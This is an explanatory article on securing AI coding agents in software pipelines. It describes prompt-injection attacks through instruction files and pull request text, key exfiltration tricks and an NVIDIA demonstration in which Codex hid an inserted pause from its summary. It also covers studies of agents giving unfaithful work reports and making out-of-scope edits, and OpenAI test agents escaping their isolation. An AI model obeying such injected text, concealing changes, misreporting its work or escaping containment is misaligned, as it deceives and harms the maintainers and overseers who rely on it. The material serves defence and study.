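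Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both routes, which suggests that models can improve at this. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Gemini model in the study, followed both instruction files, so a team can't assume that upgrading its model will solve the problem. Opus 4.7 was still vulnerable to the attack on costs, in which a maximum-length pull request description gets the agent to produce a very long answer. Each such pull request cost the project's owner $1.11, or $0.32 if the agent refused.

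The instruction-file attacks also worked outside GitHub. Isbarov and colleagues tested both Claude versions on GitLab, another code-hosting platform, and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, using workflows they wrote themselves. The instruction-file attacks succeeded in all five runs on both platforms. Attacks through ordinary pull request text failed in every run on GitLab, as they had on GitHub, but on Hugging Face they stole the token in all five runs and corrupted the review in one. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent gives pull request text the same authority as operator guidance, but they didn't examine the agent to confirm this. The replication covered one agent and two attacks, so it shows only that the problem isn't limited to GitHub.

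### Why simulated tests missed these attacks

Researchers have mostly tested agents for prompt injection in simulators, where a program replaces the shell and returns an invented result for each command. Isbarov and colleagues ran three well-known simulators, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, on 69 combinations of attack, model and task that they had already tested live on GitHub, where 14 had succeeded.

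AgentDojo predicted four of those fourteen and raised eight false alarms among the other 55. InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted none of the fourteen but still agreed with the live results more often than AgentDojo did (79.7% against 73.9%), because labeling every case safe would be correct in 55 of the 69 cases.

The simulators gave wrong results because the outcome depended on details of the runner. GitHub's standard step for copying a repository onto a runner also saves the job token in a settings file there. An agent that obeys an instruction to read this file finds a working credential on a real runner. In a simulator it finds nothing, so the attack appears to have failed. A simulator makes the opposite error when it lets data out through a network connection that the real runner would block. The researchers add that these simulators weren't designed for pipelines, and that one with a realistic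 runner would do better.

Details of the platform can also protect a project. In one attack suggested by a model, a failing test's error message contained instructions for a repair agent, which then moved a release label to unreviewed code. The attack worked in all five attempts from the repository owner's account. It never started from an outsider's account, because when a change comes from an outsider's fork, GitHub omits information that the workflow checks for. Teams should therefore test their own workflow by attacking it in a throwaway repository, from an account with no special rights.

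### Countermeasures

Isbarov and colleagues then tested defences against nine of the eleven attacks, leaving out the two that arrive only through issues. They also gave the agent five ordinary review tasks to see how much each defence interfered with normal work.

| Defence | Attacks that still succeed (of 9) | Ordinary tasks that still work (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Not saving the job token on the runner | 6 | 5 |
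| Taking shell commands away from the agent | 5 | 4 |
| Deleting Markdown files, which include CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, before the agent starts | 3 | 4 |
| Running the agent only for trusted authors | 0 | 4 |
| Letting the agent comment but not merge | 9 | 4 |
| The first three defences together | 2 | 4 |
| The first three, plus trusted authors only | 0 | 3 |

Not saving the token takes one line of configuration (`persist-credentials: false`) and had no drawbacks in the test, so the researchers recommend it for every repository, with or without an agent. It doesn't protect other credentials, such as the key that model usage is billed to.

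The filter for trusted authors stopped all nine attacks, but only because they all came from people outside the trusted list. It refuses to review strangers' contributions automatically, and for many open-source projects those are the contributions that most need reviewing. On these figures it does better than the full combination, since it stops as many attacks and keeps one more task. The other layers would matter if an attacker took over a trusted account or had got a malicious instruction file merged earlier, but the test included neither case.

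The researchers recommend using the first three defences together for a project that has to review strangers' work automatically. This still leaves two possible attacks, the one on costs and the one that corrupts a review through the pull request's description.

Most of these defences don't stop corrupted reviews because the agent reads the code, as it should, and simply leaves out a finding. It runs no forbidden command, reads no secret and contacts no strange address, so a technical control has nothing to block. Under the "Agents Rule of Two", which Microsoft recommends, an agent should never combine all three of untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. A review agent with no secrets satisfies this rule and can still post a misleading review.

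Even if the agent can't merge changes, a person may still rely on its corrupted review. GitHub posts Copilot's reviews as comments by default, so they don't count towards the approvals a change needs. But a busy maintainer who sees no security complaints in the review may check the change less closely.

Deleting the instruction files works against attacks that corrupt reviews through them, but it also hides genuine documentation changes from the agent. It requires a complete list of the files that agents follow as instructions, and vendors keep adding to that list. Google's program also loads custom commands from files in another format, and Anthropic's accepts custom tools written as code. Isbarov and colleagues didn't test whether either could be used for attacks, but a filter for Markdown files would miss both.

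All of these results rest on only five runs per combination. At a 95% confidence level, an attack that failed in all five runs could still have a true success rate as high as 43%, and one that succeeded in all five could have a rate as low as 57%. This uncertainty matters most for the apparent failures, because an attacker can keep trying. An attack that works one time in ten would fail in all five runs about 59% of the time, but someone who opened twenty such pull requests would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

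All of the more than fifty combinations on GitHub came out at either five or zero. This is somewhat reassuring, because some mixed results should have turned up if success rates in the middle were common. The researchers also had a model rewrite two of the attacks in ten different ways for each route, and the results against Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't change. But none of this would reveal an attack that works one time in fifty, so the zeros for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 don't show that those models are immune.

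### Five signs of steering

A pull request from an outsider that adds or changes an instruction file is the easiest sign to detect, because a simple check of the list of changed files can find it before the agent starts. OWASP recommends treating these files like the pipeline's own configuration and requiring explicit approval for any change. Most such changes are probably innocent, since contributors do improve a project's conventions, but false alarms take little time to dismiss because a maintainer can read a short text file in a minute.

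The check will miss instruction files that arrive some other way. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports that Novee Security presented attacks on agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at the Black Hat security conference in August, having carried them out in the vendors' own repositories. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that an attacker could get one agent in OpenAI's workflow for finding duplicate issues to leave behind a file that steered the next agent. The vendors have issued fixes, but Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories. A team should also watch for instruction files that appear on the runner during a job.

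Secrets or encoded text in an agent's comments are much stronger evidence. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* describes the attack on Anthropic's review agent, in which two credentials appeared in a comment as review "findings". A scanner that looks for the usual format of a key can miss one that the agent has altered. Guan had Copilot encode its output and push it to the repository as an ordinary change. In a laboratory test, Microsoft's researchers used the pretext of a compliance review to get Claude Code Action to cut the first seven characters off a key, and GitHub's scanner didn't recognise the rest. Anthropic has since closed the gap that let the agent read that key, but the same method would work on any other key an agent can reach.

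Any long, random-looking string in an agent's output is therefore worth flagging. Some will be harmless, such as checksums or Git commit hashes, and a program can compare those with known values. But this sign comes late, and if the repository is public, anyone may have copied the secret by the time the alarm goes off.

Unexpected outbound connections can give an earlier warning if someone has listed the addresses the job needs. One of Novee's attacks on Claude Code sent data out by encoding it in requests to a Hugging Face repository that the attacker controlled. A team that works with AI models might well permit connections to Hugging Face, so checking only the site's name could miss this attack. An unusual number of requests, or requests for files that don't exist, would be more revealing. GitHub now runs Copilot's reviews behind a firewall by default, though not on runners that customers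 host themselves. The absence of unexpected connections doesn't prove much, because the Comment and Control attacks sent their data out through GitHub, which all these jobs have to contact.

If outside text stops an agent from criticising security code it would normally criticise, the logs show nothing unusual. GitInject's baseline runs suggest reviewing the same change twice, once with the contributor's instruction files and once with the project's own. If the second review reports a flaw that the first missed, the contributor's file is a likely cause. Models vary from run to run, so one difference is weak evidence, but the same difference in several pairs would be hard to attribute to chance. The comparison doubles the work of a review, so a team might reserve it for changes that touch logins, permissions or encryption. It also won't help if the instructions are in the pull request's description,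 unless the second review leaves out the description too. A remark in the review that another team handles a certain kind of flaw is also a clue if no such team exists, and checking it doesn't require a second review.

The last sign is a summary that doesn't match the change. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* demonstrates it with a small program that prints a greeting. NVIDIA's security testers wrote a malicious library for the program to use, then asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to change the greeting:

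1. The library ran during the build, as outside packages often do. It recognised Codex's environment by a variable that is present there, and did nothing on ordinary machines.
2. It wrote an AGENTS.md file that contained orders to insert a five-minute pause at the start of the program, to ignore the user's request, and to keep the pause out of every summary and description.
3. Codex read the file as project guidance and inserted the pause. It also added a comment in the code asking any AI that summarised the change to leave the pause out.
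4. The summary of the pull request didn't mention the pause. The greeting in the resulting code was still the old one.

Anyone who compared the summary with the diff would have seen the pause, the odd comment and the absence of the new greeting. Checking the files in the pull request would not have revealed the instruction file, because it was never committed. Codex's internet access was off, so there was no connection to notice either.

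OpenAI decided in August 2025 not to change anything, reasoning that a malicious library is already dangerous without an agent. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment, and the library could indeed have paused the program by itself. But the agent puts the attacker's change into the project's own source code, where it would remain after someone removed the library.

Harmless edits, such as automatic formatting or updated package lists, often cause mismatches between a summary and the change it describes, so a count of unexplained files is a weak sign. The sign is strong when the unexplained part affects how the software runs. It is stronger still when the code contains a message asking AI reviewers to leave something out, because there is hardly ever an innocent reason for such a request.

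### Data that act as instructions

The second assumption of older automation, that data are not instructions, was never safe. Attackers have long typed database commands into web forms, for example, and programmers learned to pass the user's text to the database separately from the command, so that the database won't run that text as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation, since it processes the request and the material it is working on in the same way.

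Two researchers at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, asked agents from Anthropic and OpenAI to check an untrusted library for security problems, and showed that an attacker could use the library to run code on the user's machine. The institute argues that the most advanced models cannot distinguish untrusted data from safe instructions, and concludes that nobody can fix this problem within the model. It advises against any agent that reads untrusted data and can also run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems.

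Most of the models in GitInject refused instructions in pull request text that they obeyed in an instruction file. They do distinguish between the two, though imperfectly, so it goes too far to say that models don't. The evidence so far does fit the claim that no model can guarantee the distinction.

Instruction files are a harder problem because a model cannot determine who wrote them. Opus 4.7 reported the faulty token comparison even though the file contained a rule against reporting it. It would presumably have done the same if the project's real owner had written that rule and had a separate security team. A model that resists this attack may therefore also disregard some of its owner's real wishes. The pipeline, however, can check which branch a file came from and whether the project has accepted it.

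It is safer to assume that any text an outsider could have written may act as an instruction, whatever file or field it is in. A project open to strangers should load instruction files only from code its maintainers have already accepted, and keep secrets away from any agent that reads strangers' issues or pull requests. The triage agent could still read the complaint about due dates in New Zealand. If somebody had hidden an instruction in it, the likely damage would be a wrong label, a misleading comment or a larger bill.

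## Change review: signs in the code, and who can catch them

Teams usually first see an agent's work as a finished pull request, and change review means judging that pull request before it merges. Unlike someone who approves a single command while the agent is working and has to guess the result, a reviewer sees the result but not the steps that produced it. Change review can catch an agent that makes a vulnerability scan optional so that the invoice build passes, because that edit appears in the diff, the line-by-line comparison of old and new code. It could not have prevented the PocketOS deletion, which left no trace in the code.

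### Signs in a finished change

The easiest sign to look for is a changed file that the task gave no reason to touch. The number of changed files is a poor guide, because *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that agents and humans both change a median of two when they first submit a pull request, although agents more often combine several purposes in one. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) examined 20,574 real sessions and found that actions beyond the stated scope made up 10.2% of the episodes in which an agent departed from what the developer wanted. Because that is a share of failures, it doesn't show how often an ordinary change contains extra work.

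The wording of a request can make an agent much more likely to do extra work. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) asked three Anthropic models to review and fix five pull requests that were already correct. Haiku 4.5 made needless edits in 16 of 25 runs and Sonnet 5.5 in all 25. Fable 5.1 made needless edits in 20 and deleted the feature in the other five. When the models worked with an external checker, which found nothing to fix, they left the code alone in all 75 runs. A reviewer who suspects that part of a change is unnecessary can use the test from *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), which removes that part and checks whether the rest still does the job.

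Weakened tests are more serious, because they remove evidence the reviewer relies on. An agent might delete a failing test, or loosen it until the faulty code passes. Agents don't seem to delete tests more often than people do, though. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison in which human pull requests more often changed or deleted existing tests, while those with agent involvement more often added new ones. Deleting a test is suspicious unless the feature it covers is also being removed.

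New tests can also be weak. A mock is a stand-in for a real component, such as a fake payment service, and a test that uses one can pass while the real component fails. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 36% of agents' test commits added mocks, against 26% of other test commits. Existing tests often don't run the changed code. According to *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), existing tests ran 61.5% of the lines that agents changed in Java projects but 27.0% in Python projects. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests they ran none of the changed lines, so passing those tests gave no evidence about the new code.

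Disabled checks and wildcard permissions are harder to quantify. A wildcard permission uses an asterisk in place of an action or resource name, so it covers all of them. AWS's *Balancing speed and safety* lists wildcard permissions and disabled tests among the risks of coding agents but gives no rates. A program can search every diff for an asterisk in an access policy, or for a setting such as `continue-on-error: true`, which lets a GitHub job continue after a failed step. Either may be justified in a throwaway test account, and the change's author should be able to explain why in a sentence.

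Models also sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. *PackMonitor* (2026) cites an older finding that 19.7% of recommended packages were invented. The title of a re-test on newer models, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), suggests that this figure is out of date but the problem remains. An invented name usually makes the build fail. But if an attacker notices that models keep producing the name and registers a malicious package under it, that package will install normally. A reviewer should therefore check who published an unfamiliar package, and when, even if it installs without trouble.

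Edits to pipeline definitions are a weak warning sign by themselves because they are common. Ghaleb (2026), in *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, found them in 2,383 of 33,580 pull requests by agents (7.1%). More generally, *An Empirical Study of the Evolution of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) found that roughly 7% of workflow files change each week. Ghaleb also found that builds succeeded about as often with agents' pipeline edits as without them (75.6% against 74.9%). This is weak evidence that the edits are safe, since removing a check also makes a build more likely to succeed.

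An edit to the agent's own configuration deserves more suspicion, because it can change what the agent is allowed to do next time. AWS warns against the setting `autoApprove: ["*"]`, which removes the approval prompt from every tool call. If a project shares such settings through its repository, one merged line could turn off the prompts for the whole team.

Finally, an agent may claim work it didn't do, such as tests it never ran. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 agent reports with the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%). Invented test runs are probably a small share of these claims, because in a separate set of 339 faulty claims, most overstated what the work had achieved and only 21 (6.2%) misreported the result of a check. For example, one agent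 filtered a code checker's output down to the line that counts the files checked, then reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error.

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, report a far lower figure, with 406 of 23,247 pull request descriptions (1.7%) clearly failing to match the code. Their formula compares a description's length, stated purpose and mentioned file types with the diff, so it catches only gross mismatches, and it missed 45% of these mismatches in a hand-labelled sample. Yang and colleagues instead checked individual claims against the agent's log.

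Maintainers merged 28.3% of the 406 mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the rest. This gap may overstate how often reviewers notice a mismatch, since 234 of the 406 came from GitHub Copilot and only eight of those merged, perhaps because many were unfinished drafts. For the other four agents, maintainers merged 107 of 172 mismatched pull requests (62%) and about 83% of those that matched.

A reviewer should take test results from the pipeline's record, not the agent's account. A model can check the agent's other claims if it has the log. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that found 87% of the unfaithful claims, while the same model found 60% when simply asked to look for them.

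### Combining pattern rules with a model's reading

A program can find many of these signs by matching text, but their meaning depends on the rest of the change. Elastic, a search and security software company, has an open-source detector for pipeline changes that combines pattern rules with a model.

The detector first picks out changed files that can affect a pipeline, including workflow definitions, build files, package lists, and editor settings that can start a program when someone opens a folder. It takes up to 10,000 characters of each file's diff. Elastic applies this limit per file because an attacker could otherwise put a large harmless edit first and push the malicious lines past a single overall limit.

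The detector then checks the diffs against more than 50 patterns for known dangers, such as a reference to a secret, or output encoded twice to hide it from the log. A match alone never blocks a change. The detector passes the matches to Claude, along with the diffs, the commit dates and a profile of the author, and Claude assesses whether the matches matter in context. A command that downloads a file, for instance, could be fetching a well-known tool or sending data out. Claude returns a verdict with a severity and reasons, and the team can choose to fail pull requests above a certain severity.

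Pattern matching gives the same result every time, but a model is needed to judge the code's purpose. An attacker may steer the model through the text it reads, but the list of pattern matches at least points it to the dangerous lines.

Elastic tests the detector on 19 malicious and four harmless example changes. The malicious examples follow real incidents, so they are a reasonable check that the patterns work. Four harmless examples are far too few to estimate the false alarm rate, because a detector that flags almost half of all harmless changes could still pass all four. A team should run the detector on a few hundred of its own past changes before letting it block anything.

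### The Snowflake workflow flaw

In June 2026 Snowflake, a data-storage company, merged a faulty change to a workflow in one of its public repositories. The workflow ran whenever anyone opened an issue, and it held a login token for Jira, the system where Snowflake tracks its work. Wiz (2026), a security company, described what had changed. The old version put the issue's title in an environment variable and passed it to a tool that treated it as data. The new version pasted the title into a shell command, between single quotes:

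`TITLE=$(echo '${{ github.event.issue.title }}' | sed ...)`

The `sed` part was meant to make quotation marks in the title harmless, but GitHub inserts the title before the shell starts. A single quote in the title therefore ended the quoted text early, and the shell ran whatever followed as a command. The workflow also had a condition that appeared to restrict who could start it, but the condition checked a field that issues don't have, so anyone could start the workflow.

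The change went live on 18 June. GitHub's security scan had analysed the final version of the pull request, including this file, without flagging the flaw. On 23 June Wiz's autonomous testing agent found the flaw and opened an issue with a malicious title. The first attempt failed with a syntax error, so the agent corrected the title and obtained the token. The token gave read access to Snowflake's engineering, compliance and bug-bounty projects. Snowflake restored the old method that day and replaced the token the next day. It says its investigation found no unauthorised access, though its logs aren't public.

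Wiz first reported that an AI had written the faulty lines, because the merged commit listed GitHub's Copilot Autofix as a co-author. The Next Web's *GitHub disputes Wiz’s claim that Copilot Autofix wrote a Snowflake flaw* explains that GitHub had combined all the pull request's commits into one, which kept every co-author's name, but Copilot's commit had changed a different file. GitHub attributes the faulty commit, dated 25 August 2025, to a named Snowflake engineer. Wiz corrected its post within hours and now says it is unclear whether the change was AI-assisted. The engineer could still have used AI, since developers often commit AI-written code under their own names.

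The companies also disagree about whether Copilot reviewed the change. Wiz's corrected post says that it did and found no problem, but GitHub denies it. In ITPro's *Wiz CTO speaks out amid confusion over Snowflake-GitHub Copilot flaw*, Wiz's technology chief, Ami Luttwak, instead says that GitHub's code scanner missed the lines. His account and GitHub's denial could both be true, because Autofix suggests fixes for problems the scanner reports, and here the scanner reported none. Google owns Wiz and Microsoft owns GitHub, so neither company is neutral.

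If Snowflake had required extra review for commits with an AI author, the rule would not have applied to the faulty commit, which listed a person as its author. A rule triggered by any AI co-author would have covered the whole pull request, but only by accident, and it might well have drawn reviewers' attention to the harmless file that Copilot had edited. A rule for workflows that handle outsiders' text and hold a credential would have applied no matter who wrote the code.

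Extra review might still have missed the flaw, because a reviewer would have needed to know that GitHub inserts the title before the shell runs. A fixed rule against pasting issue titles into shell commands would have been more reliable. GitHub had published guidance against this pattern a month before the date of the faulty commit.

### Twice as many changes

Careful review becomes harder to provide as the number of changes grows. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

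| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that a human approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

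Output per developer rose to 2.09 times the earlier level. AI probably didn't cause all of this increase, because developers chose when to adopt the tools. The researchers' more cautious estimate of AI's effect is 1.46 times.

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and its pool of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Based on the shares in the table, people commented on roughly two thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no human reviewed grew about ninefold.

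He and colleagues describe merge and revert rates as stable, although the merge rate fell by six points. A revert undoes a merged change, usually because something has visibly gone wrong. The flat revert rate is therefore fair evidence that the share of merged changes that broke things straight away didn't rise sharply. But with about three times as many changes, the same rate means about three times as many reverts.

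The revert rate is a much weaker measure of security, because a vulnerable change can work well until somebody attacks it. Snowflake also repaired its workflow with a new pull request, which a count of reverts could miss. Even if a team reverted every vulnerable change, an increase in such changes would be hard to see in the revert rate. If a company reverts 2% of its changes, and the share that introduce a vulnerability doubles from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, the revert rate would rise only from 2.0% to 2.1%. He and colleagues caution that their measures miss defects and incidents. To learn about security, the company would need specialists to examine a random sample of merged changes from before and after the target.

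### A revised process

Review can start with a written scope, before there is any code. AWS recommends listing what must change and what must stay the same. For the invoice task, the scope might say to correct due dates for New Zealand and leave the tax calculation, existing tests and pipeline files alone. A reviewer can compare this with the list of changed files in seconds. A written scope may also restrain the agent. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a benchmark in which removing the explicit scope statement raised Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions from 0.0% to 17.1%.

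The depth of review should depend on what a change could affect. Reviewers can judge this by asking who can trigger the code, what credentials it runs with, and whether anyone can undo the damage. AWS suggests a light review for routine changes and a second reviewer for sensitive ones. The author's identity is a poor substitute for these questions, because commit records don't reliably show who or what wrote a line, and the Snowflake flaw would have been just as dangerous whether a person or an AI wrote it.

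If a model reviews changes, it should be a different model from the one that wrote them. AWS points out that two sessions of the same model can share blind spots. Using a different model is sensible, but AWS offers no measurements of how much it helps. Two models trained on similar material may also miss the same flaw.

The reviewing model should report problems without fixing them. The needless edits in *Fixed or Deleted?* came from agents that had to review and fix code at the same time. Even a reviewer that only asks questions can prompt needless changes. In one case in *Adversarial Review* (2026), a reviewing model asked what would happen if a user called a certain function separately, and the writing agent added code outside the task. The change then failed its tests, although a simpler 24-line version had passed. The written scope should therefore apply to the reviewing model too.

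Sensitive files, such as pipeline definitions, access policies, package lists and the agent's configuration, need named owners who must approve any change. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 67.5% of pull requests that people made with AI came from contributors who didn't own the code, and that projects approved work from contributors with little ownership faster, and with less scrutiny, than work from core members. An owner can become a bottleneck, so each file should have at least two, and the list of sensitive files should be short.

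An approval should lapse when anything it relied on changes, which often includes files the approver never opened. Suppose a person approves a deployment workflow that contains only the command to run Terraform. Other files determine what Terraform creates and who can access it. Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, studied 20 public repositories in which an approved file depends on others in this way. Of the 542 commits that changed a file the run reads, 296 (54.6%) left the approved file untouched, so an approval tied to that file alone would have remained valid after all 296. In one demonstration, a one-line edit to a configuration file reduced the human approvals needed for high-risk changes from one to zero, and the check on the approved policy file still passed.

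For an ordinary pull request, the simplest solution is to approve one exact commit and deploy only that commit, so any later edit ends the approval. This is too strict for a standing approval, such as permission to run a deployment every night, because an edit to an unrelated file would also end it. Hossen proposes tying standing approvals to every file the run reads, which in these repositories would mean renewing the approval on about one commit in ten.

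Listing the files is the hard part. Claude Code and Codex listed all of them in 59 of 62 runs, but two of the three incomplete lists were for a Terraform deployment and contained no Terraform files. It is safer to take the list from the deployment tool's record of the files it reads. Packages and other material from outside the repository need separate controls, such as pinned versions.

### Merging low-risk changes without a human

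One reason to let some changes merge automatically is that many human reviews contribute little. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people approved about half of all pull requests without comment, before and after the target. Some of those approvals surely followed a careful reading, but AWS warns that people who have to approve everything begin to approve by reflex. Reviewing a spelling correction also takes time away from reviewing a workflow that holds a credential. If the team merges the spelling correction automatically, nobody will later assume that a person checked it.

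The strongest objection is that a change can look harmless until someone reads it carefully. Snowflake's pull request was titled "Update jira workflows", which sounds like housekeeping. Passing tests may show little, as they did for most of the Python pull requests above. Even a documentation change can be dangerous if agents load the file as instructions. Attackers would also learn which changes skip review and try to make theirs look the same.

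The disagreement is mostly about whether a program can recognise low-risk changes. It can do so reliably from a file's location, but not from a title or a line count. A team could list the folders whose files no job runs and no agent loads, such as help pages and translations, and automatically merge only changes that stay within them. Changes to the Snowflake workflow or CLAUDE.md would then not merge automatically. This would save less time than supporters of automatic merging might hope, because most code is outside the listed folders. There is not yet good evidence for extending automatic merging to application code, and a flat revert rate, the obvious argument for doing so, would be weak support.

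A team that merges changes automatically should still have someone read a random sample afterwards. If it merges 400 changes a month this way and 1% are harmful, reading 20 a month gives an 18% chance of finding a harmful one in the first month and about a 91% chance over a year. That is too slow to stop an attack, but it would show whether the list of folders was a mistake.

### Reviewers who understand and keep pace

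The third assumption of older automation was that reviewers understand the changes they review and keep pace with them. At the company in He and colleagues' study, reviewers fell behind, and the company responded by letting more changes bypass them.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that work on AI. People there reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, the same share as before coding agents arrived. The rate was typically about eight points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. The larger drop was among "fleet operators", contributors whose output suggests that they run many agents. The share of their pull requests that people reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to about 40% in repositories active throughout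 the period. Reviewers therefore seem to fall behind mainly with the contributors who produce the most.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers look harder at agents' work. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments than pull requests from humans, and He and colleagues found about 9% more human comments on pull requests with an AI label. But a comment doesn't prove that the reviewer understood the change. Maintainers merged 62% of the pull requests that agents other than Copilot had plainly misdescribed, and they probably missed the mismatch in some of them.

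Before teams used agents, a reviewer might only glance at a change, but the developer who had written it by hand normally understood it. When an agent writes the code and a person approves it without reading it, possibly nobody understands it or can explain it when it fails.

It is safer to assume that a team can read only a limited number of changes properly each week and won't understand the rest. If it can read 40 and its agents open 100, it should read the 40 that could do the most damage. Otherwise, which changes get read will depend on when they arrive and whether a reviewer has time.

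## Credentials and isolation

Change review comes too late when an agent deletes a database while still working on a fix. The damage is then limited by which credentials the agent can get and which machines it can connect to.

In a post on how agents access its cloud services, AWS advises teams to assume that an agent could use every permission they grant it, and to ask how much harm it could do outside its intended job. But the blast radius also includes whatever the agent can reach with credentials nobody granted it, like the token PocketOS's agent found in an unrelated file. Each system the agent can reach may hold credentials for others, so a team has to trace this access until it finds no new systems.

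### One repair agent with two different tokens

Suppose the company with the wrong invoice dates has an agent that repairs failed builds of its billing service. The developer who set it up gave it her own access token because that took a minute and worked immediately. Later, the company replaces her token with one that the pipeline issues for each repair.

| What the agent can reach | Developer's own token | Token for one repair |
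|---|---|---|
| Code | Read and change 40 repositories | Read the billing repository, push to one branch |
| Staging | Change or delete anything | Install and restart the billing service |
| Production | Change or delete anything, because she is sometimes on call | No access |
| Backups | Delete | No access |
| Credentials stored in those places | Live payment key, key for publishing the company's shared library | Test payment key |
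| Lifetime | 90 days | One hour |

The agent could use the live payment key to refund customers' payments and the publishing key to alter a library that all the company's other services install. The permissions listed for the developer's token include neither power. The chain of access from the repair token ends at the test payment key, because that key cannot move money.

With the narrower token, the agent could still break the staging copy of the billing service or push bad code, which change review would have to catch. The right-hand column is also accurate only if the agent can't read other credentials. If a colleague once pasted the production database password into a staging settings file while debugging, and the agent can read that file, its blast radius includes production again.

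### What each measure prevents

If each agent has its own identity, the team can see which agent took an action and cut off its access without locking out a developer. A separate identity doesn't block any action by itself, but it allows different rules for agents and people, such as refusing deletions only when an agent requests them. AWS can label requests that arrive through its managed servers for MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools), and callers can't fake the label. But an agent with a shell can call the cloud directly, and those requests carry no label. A separate role for the agent identifies its requests in both cases.

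Short-lived credentials, issued for each job, limit how long a thief can use a stolen token. If a token leaks at a random point in its lifetime, a 90-day token keeps working for another 45 days on average, and a one-hour token for another 30 minutes. A short lifetime helps much less against the agent itself, which can do its damage while the token is valid and may need only seconds, as in the nine-second PocketOS deletion.

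The credential therefore has to be narrow as well as short-lived. AWS recommends that an agent's program request temporary credentials for each tool and attach an extra policy to the request. The agent then gets only the permissions that appear in both its role and the extra policy, so the policy can only remove permissions. A team can't build this into an off-the-shelf coding tool because it doesn't control the tool's code, but it can give the tool its own role and have the security team cap that role's permissions.

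Keeping secrets out of files and parent processes prevents an agent from copying credentials that only its tools need. The one-line checkout setting that Isbarov and colleagues tested removes one such credential. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends that external testers of its models keep API keys outside the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agent runs. A separate program can then add the key to permitted requests as they leave, so the agent can use the key but can't read it or take it elsewhere.

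An agent that reads outsiders' text should have read-only access wherever the task allows, so that a hidden instruction can't make it change anything. AWS points out that many analysis and reporting tasks need only read access. It also warns that permissions tend to accumulate, because developers add them as an agent gains new tools and rarely remove the old ones. Somebody has to check an agent's permissions over time, because one that started out read-only may be able to delete things a year later.

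Read-only access doesn't stop an agent from disclosing what it reads. Restricting outbound connections to a list of permitted addresses blocks uploads to other servers, but data can still leave through a permitted site such as GitHub.

Separate staging and production accounts protect against an agent that mistakes one environment for the other. If staging credentials don't work in production, an agent that tries to use them on the production database by mistake gets an error message.

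Backups that the agent's identity can't delete are the last resort if every other safeguard fails. They should be in a separate account with different credentials, and recent enough to be worth restoring. They can't undo a disclosure, such as a leaked customer list.

### Standing warning signs

A token that several jobs share is a warning sign. Nobody can tell from the log which job used it, or revoke it for one job without breaking the others. A long-lived token is another warning sign, because copies of it accumulate in settings files and logs.

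Another warning sign is a single identity shared by a person and an agent. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), a post for NIST, warns against lending agents a user's credentials. According to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese article about the post, one reason is that lending credentials makes it hard to establish who carried out an action, which can be a legal as well as a security problem when the action is a payment or the release of a medical record.

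An engineer can easily test for unlimited outbound access by opening a shell on the runner and requesting a web page that the job has no reason to visit. If the page loads, any secret the agent can read could probably be sent out the same way.

The last sign is a credential with no known owner. It is likely to stay active after it is no longer needed because no one feels entitled to remove it, and no one would notice if an agent began to use it.

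A team that finds several of these signs could start with any runner that breaks the Rule of Two by giving one agent text from outsiders, secrets and open outbound access.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Two AI developers found out in July 2026 that their test environments were less isolated than they had believed. OpenAI's technical report describes the more complicated failure. OpenAI measures how well its models can hack by running them as agents in containers, with some safeguards off. The containers had no direct internet connection. Agents fetched software from OpenAI's internal package service, which many jobs accessed with the same credential.

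It was wrong to assume that a machine without a direct internet connection is isolated. The package service had its own connection, and by 26 May agents had used flaws in the service to reach the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about a port sweep, a search for machines that accept connections, inside the research network. Responders traced it to a hacking test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs.

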